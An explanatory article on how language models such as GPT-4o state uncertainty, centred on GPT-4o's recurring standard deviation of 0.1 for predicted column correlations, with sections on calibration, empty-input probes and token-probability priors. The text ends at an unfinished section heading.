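# Default values in the uncertainty that language models state

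## What a stated uncertainty is and when it counts as a default

In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025) asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to predict correlations between columns of data tables and to state its uncertainty as a standard deviation. The model gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for about three pairs in four. It also gave 0.1 for nearly all pairs of columns with meaningless names.

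A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use these models to answer questions and increasingly pass the answers straight to other software, so they need to know how reliable the answers are. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model. The number or phrase it gives is a *stated uncertainty*, also called "verbalised uncertainty" or "verbalised confidence". A *default value* is a stated uncertainty that recurs across many prompts even though the evidence differs between them. If GPT-4o's 0.1 is a default, it doesn't measure what the model knows about a particular pair of columns.

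### Three ways to get an uncertainty

Asking a model for its uncertainty requires only the text it generates. The prompt requests an answer along with a percentage, a standard deviation or a word such as "certain", and the model generates the uncertainty the same way it generates the answer. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the number comes from a calculation. A bad result can therefore have two causes, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The model may have no usable internal signal of its uncertainty, or it may have one and put it into words badly.

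Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty from its token probabilities, without asking it how confident it is. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Long answers get low probabilities however good they are, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is about 0.71. Token probabilities can still be high for a false sentence if every word fits its neighbours. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". One way to address this problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words.

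A more practical obstacle is that many current models don't provide token probabilities, so outsiders can only ask a model how confident it is or sample its answers repeatedly. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities and Google withdrew them from Gemini at version 3.1 Pro, so of the three families only OpenAI's GPT models still provide them.

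Sampling means putting the same question to the model many times and measuring how much the answers vary. For a factual question, the usual measure is the share of answers that agree, so if 12 out of 16 agree, the confidence is 0.75. For a numerical question, it can be the standard deviation of the answers. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that the variation comes from the random choice of tokens, and that using it to measure the model's degree of belief assumes that the distribution of answers happens to match the distribution of the model's beliefs. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer all 16 times.

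No ranking of the three methods holds everywhere. Matta and colleagues compared them on 1,500 short factual questions with one reasoning model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones, asking scored 0.559, token probabilities (in the true-or-false version) 0.596 and agreement among 16 samples 0.825. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that across 17 tasks, most of them multiple choice, asking did better on average than agreement at the same number of samples. A plain average of the two signals did better still, and with two samples it beat either signal alone with eight. One of the three models in that study is closely related to the Qwen model, so the questions and prompts probably account for more of the disagreement than the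 choice of model.

### Standard deviation, standard error and coverage

The *standard deviation* (σ) measures how far values scatter around their mean. In a normal distribution, the bell curve, about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate, or how much the estimate would vary if one repeated the study many times with fresh samples.

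Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, imagines a survey of 36 people whose fasting blood sugar averages 106 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 30. About 95% of individuals should then lie between 46 and 166. The average is known much more precisely. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, 30/√36 = 5, so its 95% interval, two standard errors on either side, is 96 to 116.

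The same calculation can turn a standard error back into a sample size. Someone who attaches a standard error of 5 to that average, knowing that individuals vary with a standard deviation of 30, is writing as if they had measured (30/5)² = 36 people. The number of observations that would justify a stated spread is its *implied sample size*. Computing it is informative when a language model states a spread without having seen any data.

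A *prior* is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before one sees the data. An *elicited prior* is one that an expert, or here a language model, writes down on request, often as just a mean and a standard deviation. For example, a prior for a correlation (a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together) with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 puts about 95% of its probability between 0.3 and 0.7, which is its *95% interval*. It takes many cases to check whether such intervals are wide enough. *Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals, and for 95% intervals it should be near 95%. If it is well below that, the stated spreads are too small.

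Intervals can have good coverage without reflecting much knowledge. One of Gong and Castro Fernandez's comparisons was a flat prior, which treats every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely. Its 95% interval was the same for all 2,096 real pairs of columns, yet it covered 92.3% of their observed correlations.

### Chance and missing knowledge

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares predicting a coin toss with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas no source could tell them in advance how the coin will land. Uncertainty from chance variation is called *aleatoric*, and uncertainty from missing knowledge, which more information could reduce, is called *epistemic*.

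Gong and Castro Fernandez apply the distinction to correlations, using altitude and rainfall as an example. The correlation might be 0.7 in the United States and 0.6 in Germany, and the prompt might not mention the country. Even if it did, the correlation in any one table would differ somewhat from the national figure because the table holds a random sample of places. This sampling variation is aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing the country adds epistemic uncertainty, which a line of description would remove. If the two countries are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the standard deviation from not knowing which one it is would be just 0.05, around a mean of 0.65. But a model usually doesn't know other things either, such as the region, the period, how somebody measured the rainfall, or whether the column labels mean what they appear to mean. A standard deviation that reflects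 only random sampling leaves out all of this epistemic uncertainty.

Other researchers divide aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty differently. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify uncertainty from under-specified context as aleatoric because the ambiguity is in the input. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles, and they observe that uncertainty from an under-specified question becomes reducible once the model can ask the user what was meant. Sampling variation is also reducible if somebody can collect more rows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that "reducible" is a blurry word, since it depends on what information may be added. In the correlation example, the table is fixed and the description can change, so it makes sense to call the uncertainty from the missing country epistemic and the uncertainty from sampling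 aleatoric. Under either label for the missing country, a stated uncertainty that reflects the evidence should shrink when the prompt names the country.

### Calibration and the ranking of errors

A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, those it gives with 60% confidence 60% of the time, and so on. The usual score is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

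*Ranking of errors* is a separate property, which describes whether larger stated uncertainty goes with larger or more frequent errors. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that you would win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

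When the answers are numbers, errors vary in size, and *Spearman correlation* is the more natural measure. It compares the ranking of predictions by stated uncertainty with their ranking by size of error. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. If there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of predictions and d is the difference between a prediction's two ranks. Researchers also use it to compare two kinds of uncertainty. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found Spearman correlations of only 0.13 to 0.38 between stated confidence and token probabilities in four models that are now old.

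Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every one of 1,000 answers and gets 800 of them right. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the calibration error is zero. Every AUROC bet is a tie, which counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 0.5. The 200 wrong answers have the same stated confidence as the 800 right ones, so it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Matta and colleagues show that the same happens at any level of accuracy, provided the constant confidence equals it.

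The zero also holds only when all the questions are scored together. Suppose that half the questions are about geography, where the model is right 95% of the time, and half are about law, where it is right 65% of the time. The constant 80% is then 15 points too low for geography and 15 points too high for law, but the overall score is still zero. A perfect score is harder to get on some other measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The constant model scores 0.16, while a model that gave 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one would score 0.

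A model can also rank its answers well but be very poorly calibrated. If it gave 99% to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones, it would have an AUROC of 1, but if half its answers were wrong it would be extremely overconfident. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because someone with a set of checked answers can map the stated numbers onto better ones. If the model always states the same number, no such mapping can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

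Real models fall between these extremes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published AUROC values for factual questions, across several ways of measuring confidence, and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

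### Three tests for a default

Recurrence is the easiest thing to measure. It is the share of stated uncertainties, across many prompts, that take the most common value. A high share is a reason to look further, but it proves little on its own, because the same uncertainty may be correct in every case. A good forecaster predicting a hundred tosses of fair coins will answer 50% every time, and correlations of similar strength, computed from tables of the same size, have similar standard errors. Rounding adds to the repetition, since a model that only ever writes 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 will output 0.1 whether the correct value is 0.08 or 0.13. Recurrence is evidence of a default only if one can also show that the correct uncertainty varied, for instance because the model's errors were much larger for some kinds of question than for others.

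The *empty-input probe* replaces the content words of a prompt with meaningless strings and leaves the request itself unchanged. The prompt then contains no evidence about the subject, so the uncertainty the model states cannot rest on any. If most answers to ordinary prompts give the same value, the form of the request probably produces it in both cases. This is why GPT-4o's 0.1 for meaningless column names casts doubt on its 0.1 for real ones. The probe can also expose a spread that is too narrow, because someone who knows nothing about two columns should allow for a wide range of correlations. However, a model might have a fallback value for meaningless input and still respond properly to real descriptions. Such a fallback would do little harm if it were rare on other inputs.

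The most direct test is to change the evidence and keep the question. For example, the prompt can include ten observations or a thousand, and it can include the name of the country or leave it out. We can often predict which way the uncertainty should move, and sometimes by how much, since quadrupling a sample halves the standard error. The test compares two versions of the same question, so it works even if different questions happen to call for the same uncertainty. If the stated value doesn't change when it should have halved, it is a default. Sometimes the value moves in the right direction but far too little, and then the size of the shift is more informative than a yes or no.

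A model's stated uncertainty can change with the wording of a prompt even when the evidence is the same. To check for this, researchers can rephrase the prompt without altering the evidence and see whether the value stays the same. A model that always states the same value passes this check automatically. When Matta and colleagues paraphrased factual questions, their model's stated confidence shifted by only 0.025 on average, compared with 0.163 for confidence from repeated sampling. They attributed the apparent steadiness to the fact that nearly all the stated values were already at the extremes of the scale.

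## GPT-4o and the standard deviation of 0.1 for correlations

Software can search a large collection of tables and compute thousands of correlations, but most are dull. For example, libraries with more visitors lend more books. Gong and Castro Fernandez wanted to pick out the few correlations that would surprise an expert. They had GPT-4o write a prior for each correlation without seeing the data, then compared the prior with the observed value. A correlation deserves a closer look if its value falls where the prior puts very little probability. But if the prior is too narrow, ordinary errors in the model's guess look like discoveries.

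### The pairs and the prompt

The benchmark has 2,096 pairs of columns from real tables, each with an observed correlation to check the prior against. Some of the pairs come from Kaggle, a site where people share data sets, and originate in earlier work on the same problem. In *Can Deep Neural Networks Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?*, Trummer (2021) analysed about 120,000 column pairs from around 4,000 data sets and reached 95% accuracy for long column names, so column names alone can be quite informative about a correlation.

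Gong and Castro Fernandez used stratified sampling, so their pairs range from strongly negative to strongly positive correlations. Pairs drawn at random from ordinary tables would probably include more correlations near zero. GPT-4o tended to guess too close to zero, so it would probably have done better on a random draw than on this benchmark.

For each pair, the prompt named the two columns and their table, and described the data set and each column. It asked for the Pearson correlation coefficient and for the model's confidence in that prediction, "providing the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty". The prompt stated that the standard deviation could not be zero, but gave no other guidance on its size. The practice of asking a model for a mean and a standard deviation comes from AutoElicit, a method for writing priors for regression models.

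The phrase "standard deviation" could cover the model's missing knowledge about the correlation, which the researchers wanted, or only the sampling variation. The request for confidence "in the predicted correlation" favours the first meaning. The prompt also had no field for the number of rows, which is needed to calculate the sampling variation.

### How far off the stated spread was

GPT-4o gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 1,552 of the 2,096 cases, or 74%. The 95% intervals built from its standard deviations contained the observed correlation only 49.1% of the time.

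A 95% interval with σ = 0.1 extends about 0.2 to either side of the prediction. If we treat every σ as 0.1, about half of GPT-4o's predictions missed by more than 0.2. If the errors were normally distributed, that miss rate implies a standard deviation of about 0.3, so GPT-4o's usual σ of 0.1 was about a third of what it should have been.

Other models have done worse on similar tasks. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for 95% intervals for population statistics, and the intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) puts the coverage in that study at 9% to 44% across eleven models.

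The answers for meaningless column names are better evidence than low coverage that 0.1 is a default. Low coverage shows only that the stated spread was too small on average. Gong and Castro Fernandez attribute the 0.1 to an assumed sample of 100 rows.

### What a narrow prior does to surprise

Gong and Castro Fernandez measure surprise as *information content*, −ln p(r), where r is the observed correlation and p(r) is the density that the prior gives it. The result is in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A flat prior, which treats all correlations from −1 to 1 as equally likely, has a density of 0.5 everywhere, so every observation has a surprise of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. GPT-4o's stated priors averaged 4.10 nats, which is much worse than the flat prior by this measure.

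For a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation σ, the surprise is

(r − m)² / 2σ² + ln(σ√(2π)).

Suppose the prior is centred on 0.5 and the observed correlation is −0.2, a miss of 0.7. With σ = 0.1, the miss is seven standard deviations, so the first term is 24.5, the second is −1.4, and the surprise is about 23 nats. With σ = 0.4, the miss is 1.75 standard deviations, so the first term is 1.53, the second is almost zero, and the surprise is about 1.5 nats. Both calculations allow correlations above 1, which are impossible. Cutting the wider curve off at 1 and rescaling it would lower its surprise to about 1.4 nats.

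Both calculations use the same guess and observation, but the narrow prior gives the observation a density about two billion times lower. An analyst who saw 23 nats would conclude that the data contradicted something well established, whereas 1.5 nats would suggest a somewhat unexpected value.

With σ = 0.1, the stated prior is worse than the flat one once its mean is off by just over 0.2. With σ = 0.4, the mean has to be off by more than 0.47.

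If a program flagged every correlation that fell outside its 95% interval, it would flag about 105 of the 2,096 pairs with intervals of the right width. With GPT-4o's intervals, it would flag about 1,070, and most of those would be false discoveries caused only by errors of the model's usual size.

The width matters less to someone who only wants a ranking. If σ is the same for every pair, only (r − m)² varies between pairs, so sorting by surprise gives the same order at σ = 0.1 as at σ = 0.4. A poorly chosen width does harm when someone sets a threshold or takes the surprise at face value. The quarter of pairs to which GPT-4o gave a different σ would also distort its ranking. For example, a pair with σ = 0.05 would get four times the squared-error term of a pair with σ = 0.1 and the same prediction error.

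### A prior from the same model's token probabilities

Gong and Castro Fernandez propose an alternative, the *logit-based calibrated prior*. (Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities.) They ask the model only for the correlation coefficient, not for its uncertainty, and then use the probabilities of all the numbers that the model could have written.

The first step is to list the possible number strings and find the probability of each. If the string "0.65" consists of the tokens "0", "." and "65", with probabilities of 0.9, 1 and 0.2, its probability is their product, 0.18. In practice one adds the logarithms (−0.105 + 0 − 1.609 = −1.714) and converts back at the end, because long products of small numbers cause rounding problems. Doing this for every string gives a list of correlations, each weighted by its probability.

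Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues had already computed probabilities for numbers in this way in *LLM Processes* (2024). They excluded tokens that can't be part of a number, and divided each string's probability by the width of the interval the string represents to get a density. A number with two decimals represents an interval of 0.01, so a probability of 0.18 becomes a density of 18.

Someone using a commercial model sees only part of this list. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) note in *Certain but not Probable?* that OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and only along the sequence the model chose. If the model answered 0.65, the output may show how probable a minus sign was at the start, but it can't show which digits would have followed it. OpenAI's newer models may not return the probabilities at all. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, an undated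 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says to expect the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" across the GPT-5 series.

The list also has gaps. A model might put most of its probability on 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7 and none on 0.67, and then an observed correlation of 0.67 would be infinitely surprising. *Kernel smoothing* solves this by placing a small normal curve, called a kernel, over each number on the list. Each curve is scaled by the number's weight, and the sum of the curves is the prior:

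p(r) = Σ wⱼ N(r; rⱼ, h²).

Here rⱼ is a number on the list, wⱼ is its weight and h is the standard deviation of every kernel, which sets how far the probability spreads.

Gong and Castro Fernandez argue against the alternative of fitting a single normal curve to the list, citing a chi-squared test that rejected the normal shape for 2,095 of the 2,096 pairs. This result is weaker evidence than it appears. The test requires a number of observations, and there were none, so the researchers assumed 1,000. The test statistic is proportional to that number, so a smaller assumption would have produced fewer rejections. A list made up mostly of round numbers would also fit any smooth curve badly.

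The last task is to choose h. In the untuned version, the width varied from pair to pair, with a median of 0.08, and coverage was 59.9%. The model's token probabilities were therefore also too concentrated to use directly as a prior. Toney-Wails and Wails saw similar concentration when they asked GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die. It answered "4" all ten times, with an average token probability above 0.9, although each face should have a probability of 0.167. Token probabilities describe how likely the model is to produce a given text, and a model can be nearly certain to write one number when many others are just as plausible.

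Gong and Castro Fernandez then tuned the width on 300 held-out pairs and chose 0.4, which raised coverage to 89.2%. The tuned prior got the sign of the correlation right for 78.8% of pairs, and its average error was 0.26.

| Prior | Width | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Flat from −1 to 1 | no σ | 92.3% |
| Normal, with the σ that GPT-4o stated | median 0.10 | 49.1% |
| Token probabilities, untuned | median 0.08 | 59.9% |
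| Token probabilities, tuned | 0.4 for every pair | 89.2% |

The flat prior has the highest coverage, but the tuned prior scores better on information content because it puts more probability near the right answer.

The tuned prior also uses one fixed width. It replaces the model's usual 0.1 with 0.4, a value fitted to real correlations, and this fitting accounts for the rise in coverage from 59.9% to 89.2%. It isn't clear that the improvement required token probabilities. Someone could keep the coefficients that GPT-4o stated, fit a single σ to the same 300 pairs and probably get most of it. None of the four priors in the comparison combines a stated coefficient with a fitted width, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the token probabilities from that of the fitted width. Hobor and colleagues did repair stated intervals without token probabilities. They used conformal prediction,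 which uses cases with known answers to find how much the intervals must change to reach the target coverage.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, also used priors of a fixed width. They had a language model estimate people's preferences, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and centred the priors on those estimates. They set σ to 1 for every preference, a value they chose using a development set of 100 travellers.

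A system's designers can set the width of its uncertainty even if the system never asks the model for a spread. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly asks a model whether a hypothesis is true and converts the yes and no answers into a probability distribution. Starting from a flat distribution, 27 yeses out of 30 give a standard deviation of about 0.06, and 270 out of 300 give about 0.02. The second distribution is narrower only because the program asked more often, since the model has no more evidence about the hypothesis.

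### What still differs between pairs

In the tuned prior, the kernels' locations and weights come from the model and still differ from pair to pair. They determine where the prior is centred and, to a small extent, how wide it is.

The variance of the smoothed prior is the variance of the weighted list plus h². If the model's numbers for one pair have a standard deviation of 0.05, the prior has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.4²), or 0.40. If the numbers for another pair have a standard deviation of 0.20, the prior's is 0.45. The fixed kernel therefore reduces a fourfold difference in the uncertainty shown by the model's probabilities to a difference of about 10%. Cutting the curves off at −1 and 1 can matter more. A single kernel centred on 0 then has a standard deviation of 0.38, and one centred on 0.9 has a standard deviation of 0.26, regardless of the model's information about either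 pair.

The model's own uncertainty still has a large effect on the width of the prior only when it concerns the sign of a correlation. If the weights are divided equally between 0.6 and −0.6, the standard deviation rises to 0.72. Uncertainty about the strength of a correlation adds little to the width that the kernel already gives the prior.

The centre of the prior responds to evidence. Gong and Castro Fernandez took 84 pairs for which the prior had the right sign and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro invent a context that would reverse each relationship. In one, cars have experimental engines that may explode, so drivers of powerful cars accelerate slowly. The prior switched to the new sign in all but four cases (95.2%), and the car example was one of the four. GPT-4o correctly inferred that more horsepower would mean slower acceleration, but still predicted a negative correlation between horsepower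 and acceleration time, when it should have been positive.

These imaginary worlds have no data, so the researchers used the original correlation with its sign reversed as the true value. The average information content of these assumed values was 0.25 nats under the tuned prior and 0.69 under the flat prior, so the tuned prior gave them a density about one and a half times as high, on a geometric average. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's predicted correlation depends on the description it gets, but it doesn't test whether a vaguer description makes the prior wider.

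Ranking correlations by surprise may require only that the priors have good centres. Gong and Castro Fernandez took 15 correlations from Chicago's public data that experts had marked as worth investigating, mixed them with 100 others drawn at random, and sorted all 115 by surprise. Eight of the top ten were the experts' choices. The experts' 15 choices had an average rank of 21.5, compared with 58 expected from a random order and 95.4 from sorting by strength of correlation. The sample is small, and four of the 15 concern the same hypothesis, that bike stations are more common in wealthy areas. A constant width has little effect on the order, so the success probably comes from the centres of the priors.

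It is harder to tell from the benchmark whether some pairs needed wider priors than others. The tuned prior nearly always had the right sign when the observed correlation was at least 0.7 in either direction, and its sign was least reliable around −0.15. Surprise was highest around −0.5. These results sort the pairs by observed correlation, which the model doesn't have when it predicts. Priors of equal width for every pair could produce a similar pattern if they were centered too close to zero. Finding out which pairs needed a wider prior would require sorting them by something in the prompt, such as how much the column descriptions explain.

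Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, also start from token probabilities, but try to get a separate width for each item. For each feature in a data set, they give the model several differently worded sentences, such as "The impact of age on recovery is", and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The average preference, on a logarithmic scale, becomes the centre of the prior. The disagreement between wordings becomes the prior's standard deviation, so a feature whose sign changes with the wording gets a wide prior.

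These priors improved predictions on 13 of 15 data sets in which the training data didn't represent the population. The researchers judged the priors by prediction accuracy, which doesn't show whether the wide priors were on the features that the model had misjudged. Disagreement between wordings also may not capture most of a model's uncertainty. When Zou and Liu elicited priors for regression coefficients, the errors from different paraphrases of a prompt had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. A model that makes nearly the same mistake under every wording will show little disagreement, so its prior will be too narrow.

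Arcanjo and colleagues tested stated widths more directly by asking the model Qwen3-32B for a plausible range for each of a traveller's preferences and using the ranges to set the widths of the priors. The ranges were so narrow that the priors hardly changed when the program updated them on the traveller's real choices. The researchers then multiplied all the ranges by the same factor, which corrects their overall size and keeps their relative sizes. If the model had given wider ranges to the preferences it estimated less accurately, the stretched ranges should have worked better than a single σ for every preference.

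The program learned as fast as it did with the fixed σ only after the model's own ranges were stretched about 16-fold. No factor gave significantly better log-loss, which penalises giving a low probability to what actually happened. With a factor of four, the program predicted travellers' choices more accurately after one observed choice (68.5% against 64.7%), but this advantage was gone after six. The test covered 100 travellers in one Swiss survey, so it could have missed a small benefit from the model's ranges.

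## Random strings as column names and the assumed sample of 100

To find out where the 0.1 came from, Gong and Castro Fernandez gave GPT-4o 50 pairs of columns whose names were random strings, such as "abc123" and "xzy987". The model predicted a correlation of exactly zero for all 50 pairs and gave a standard deviation of 0.1 for 46 of them. When the researchers asked what sample size it was assuming, it gave 100 in all 50 cases.

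They concluded that GPT-4o takes σ to mean the variation between random samples, and that it assumes a sample of 100 whatever the prompt contains. The probe is good evidence that GPT-4o gives 0.1 when it has no information, but there is much weaker evidence that an assumed sample of 100 produces that value.

The predicted correlation responded to the missing information, since zero is the sensible guess without any clue to the sign. The standard deviation should also have risen, but it didn't.

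The share of answers at 0.1 was 92% for the random strings and 74% for the real pairs. With 50 random-string pairs, the 95% interval for their true share runs from about 81% to 97%, so the difference is probably not chance, and real names and descriptions did move the stated σ some of the time. However, the 50 prompts differed only in meaningless characters, so they are close to 50 repeats of a single prompt. They show that GPT-4o's answer to that prompt is stable, but not what it would answer if the information were missing in some other way.

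### Earlier probes with empty inputs

Researchers were testing language models with inputs without content well before GPT-4o. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had its predecessor GPT-3 label film reviews as positive or negative. One of their prompts showed a review labelled positive and another labelled negative, followed by the review to label. When they replaced that last review with "N/A", GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although an input without content should get 50%.

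They used this figure to correct the model's predictions, dividing each label's probability by the probability that label got for "N/A" and rescaling the results to add up to one. For example, if GPT-3 scores a review as 58% positive, dividing gives 58/61.8 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 42/38.2 = 1.10 for "Negative". After rescaling, the review is only 46% positive, so its label changes to "Negative". Across a range of tasks, the correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

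The bias can be much larger than in that example. *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that a model given a prompt template with no content predicted "positive" with a probability of over 90%.

Zhao and colleagues stress that the bias depends on the whole prompt, including the choice and order of the examples. Gong and Castro Fernandez observed GPT-4o's default of 0.1 with one prompt, so a different wording might produce a different default.

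Zhao and colleagues found that the improvement in accuracy also depends on which empty input is used. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A", 77.5% with "abc" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. On news topics, "abc" did worse than "N/A" (57.3% against 64.5%). They settled on averaging over "N/A", a mask marker and the empty string.

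An empty input can also carry meaning by accident. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence were "N/A", the model leaned towards "entailment", probably because the two texts were identical. Similar-looking names in a prompt about two columns might likewise suggest that the columns are related. GPT-4o's zeros suggest that this didn't happen with the random strings.

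Strings such as "abc123" may also cause a different problem because they look like test input. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) scored candidate empty inputs by how naturally an answer template followed them. "A message without purpose." scored 0.998 and "123abc" scored 0.027. A model might respond to an obviously artificial name with a stock answer that it would rarely give to a plausible but uninformative one, such as "column A". The paper's remedy is to average over many varied empty inputs. Gong and Castro Fernandez used many strings, but all of one type.

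*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) uses an empty input as a baseline. It asks a model the same question many times without the relevant context, and uses the entropy of the answers to measure how much they vary. The entropy is zero when all the answers agree. It then adds the context and computes the share of the entropy that disappears, which is 0 if the context made no difference and 1 if it removed all the uncertainty. If we do the same with GPT-4o's stated σ, the usual result is 1 − 0.1/0.1 = 0. By that measure, the names and descriptions of real columns usually removed none of the model's stated uncertainty.

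### Why a sample of 100 would give 0.1

If two columns are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation r, computed from n rows, will usually differ a little from zero by chance. The typical size of this difference follows from a geometric argument.

Subtract each column's mean from its values. Each column is now a list of n numbers that add up to zero, so it has n − 1 free values and we can picture it as an arrow in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. Because the columns are unrelated, one arrow points in a random direction relative to the other. If we scale it to length 1, the squares of its n − 1 coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square is 1/(n − 1) on average. The correlation is one of these coordinates, the one along the other arrow. So r² is 1/(n − 1) on average, and since r itself averages zero,

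SD(r) = 1/√(n − 1).

For 100 rows this is 1/√99, or 0.1005. Gong and Castro Fernandez get the same result from the full formula for the distribution of r.

The match with GPT-4o's answer is less precise than it looks. If the model writes only one decimal, any sample size from about 46 to 400 gives a σ of 0.1. The figure of 100 comes from the model's answer to the follow-up question and couldn't have been inferred from the stated σ alone.

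### Sampling variation and ignorance

The formula gives the spread of r when the true correlation is zero, but someone who sees only the column names "abc123" and "xzy987" doesn't know whether it is. The columns could hold the same temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and then r would be 1 in a sample of any size.

A person with no idea of the true correlation might treat all values from −1 to 1 as equally likely. The standard deviation of that belief is 1/√3, or about 0.577, nearly six times GPT-4o's answer. Sampling 100 rows adds only about 0.005 on average to the variance of 0.333, which raises the standard deviation to 0.582. GPT-4o's answer is therefore about the right size for sampling variation alone, but it omits the much larger uncertainty about the true correlation.

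With four rows, the sampling formula gives 1/√3 and the distribution of r is exactly flat, so the formula can also represent complete ignorance. A model that based its uncertainty on a sample size and had no information about the columns should therefore have answered as if the sample had about four rows.

### Correlations other than zero

All 50 predictions in the probe were zero, the only correlation for which a sample of 100 gives a σ of 0.1. On real pairs, GPT-4o often predicted other values, for which the spread between samples is smaller. Points that lie close to a line give nearly the same correlation in every sample, and a perfect correlation doesn't vary at all. According to the R Documentation page for the statistical function *var_error_r*, the variance of r is approximately (1 − ρ²)²/(n − 1), where ρ is the true correlation and n is the sample size, so the standard deviation is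 about (1 − ρ²)/√(n − 1).

Gong and Castro Fernandez didn't apply this formula to their explanation. The figures below are a new calculation, not a result from their paper.

| True correlation | Standard deviation of r with 100 rows | Rows that would give 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 101 |
| 0.3 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 57 |
| 0.7 | 0.051 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 5 |

If GPT-4o calculated σ for a sample of 100 rows, it should have given about 0.05 for a predicted correlation of 0.7 and about 0.02 for 0.9. If it gave 0.1 there too, either it wasn't assuming a fixed sample of 100, or it was wrongly applying the formula for zero correlation.

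The row counts in the lower part of the table are rough. *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation* (Gnambs, 2023) compared ten ways of calculating this spread and found them all largely unbiased for samples of at least 40. For smaller samples, a version with n − 3 in place of n − 1 did best. Using it would raise the 27 rows to 29 and the 5 rows to about 7.

Rounding weakens the test, because it leaves only strong predicted correlations able to count clearly against the explanation. If GPT-4o rounded to one decimal, 100 rows would give a σ of 0.1 for every correlation up to about 0.7. If it also used values such as 0.05, σ should have switched from 0.1 to 0.05 at a correlation of about 0.5. Gong and Castro Fernandez don't report how the stated σ varied with the predicted coefficient. The 26% of real pairs with another σ might be mostly the strongly correlated ones, as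 the formula requires, or they might be scattered at random. A table of σ against the predicted coefficient would show which, without new queries to the model.

A sample of 100 rows is an arbitrary assumption, even for someone who wants only the sampling variation. Some of the benchmark's pairs come from data sets that Trummer collected from Kaggle, which have 103,126 rows on average. In a table of that size, the sampling variation at zero correlation would be 0.003, though a few very large tables may account for much of the average.

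### Could unrelated columns justify a narrow spread?

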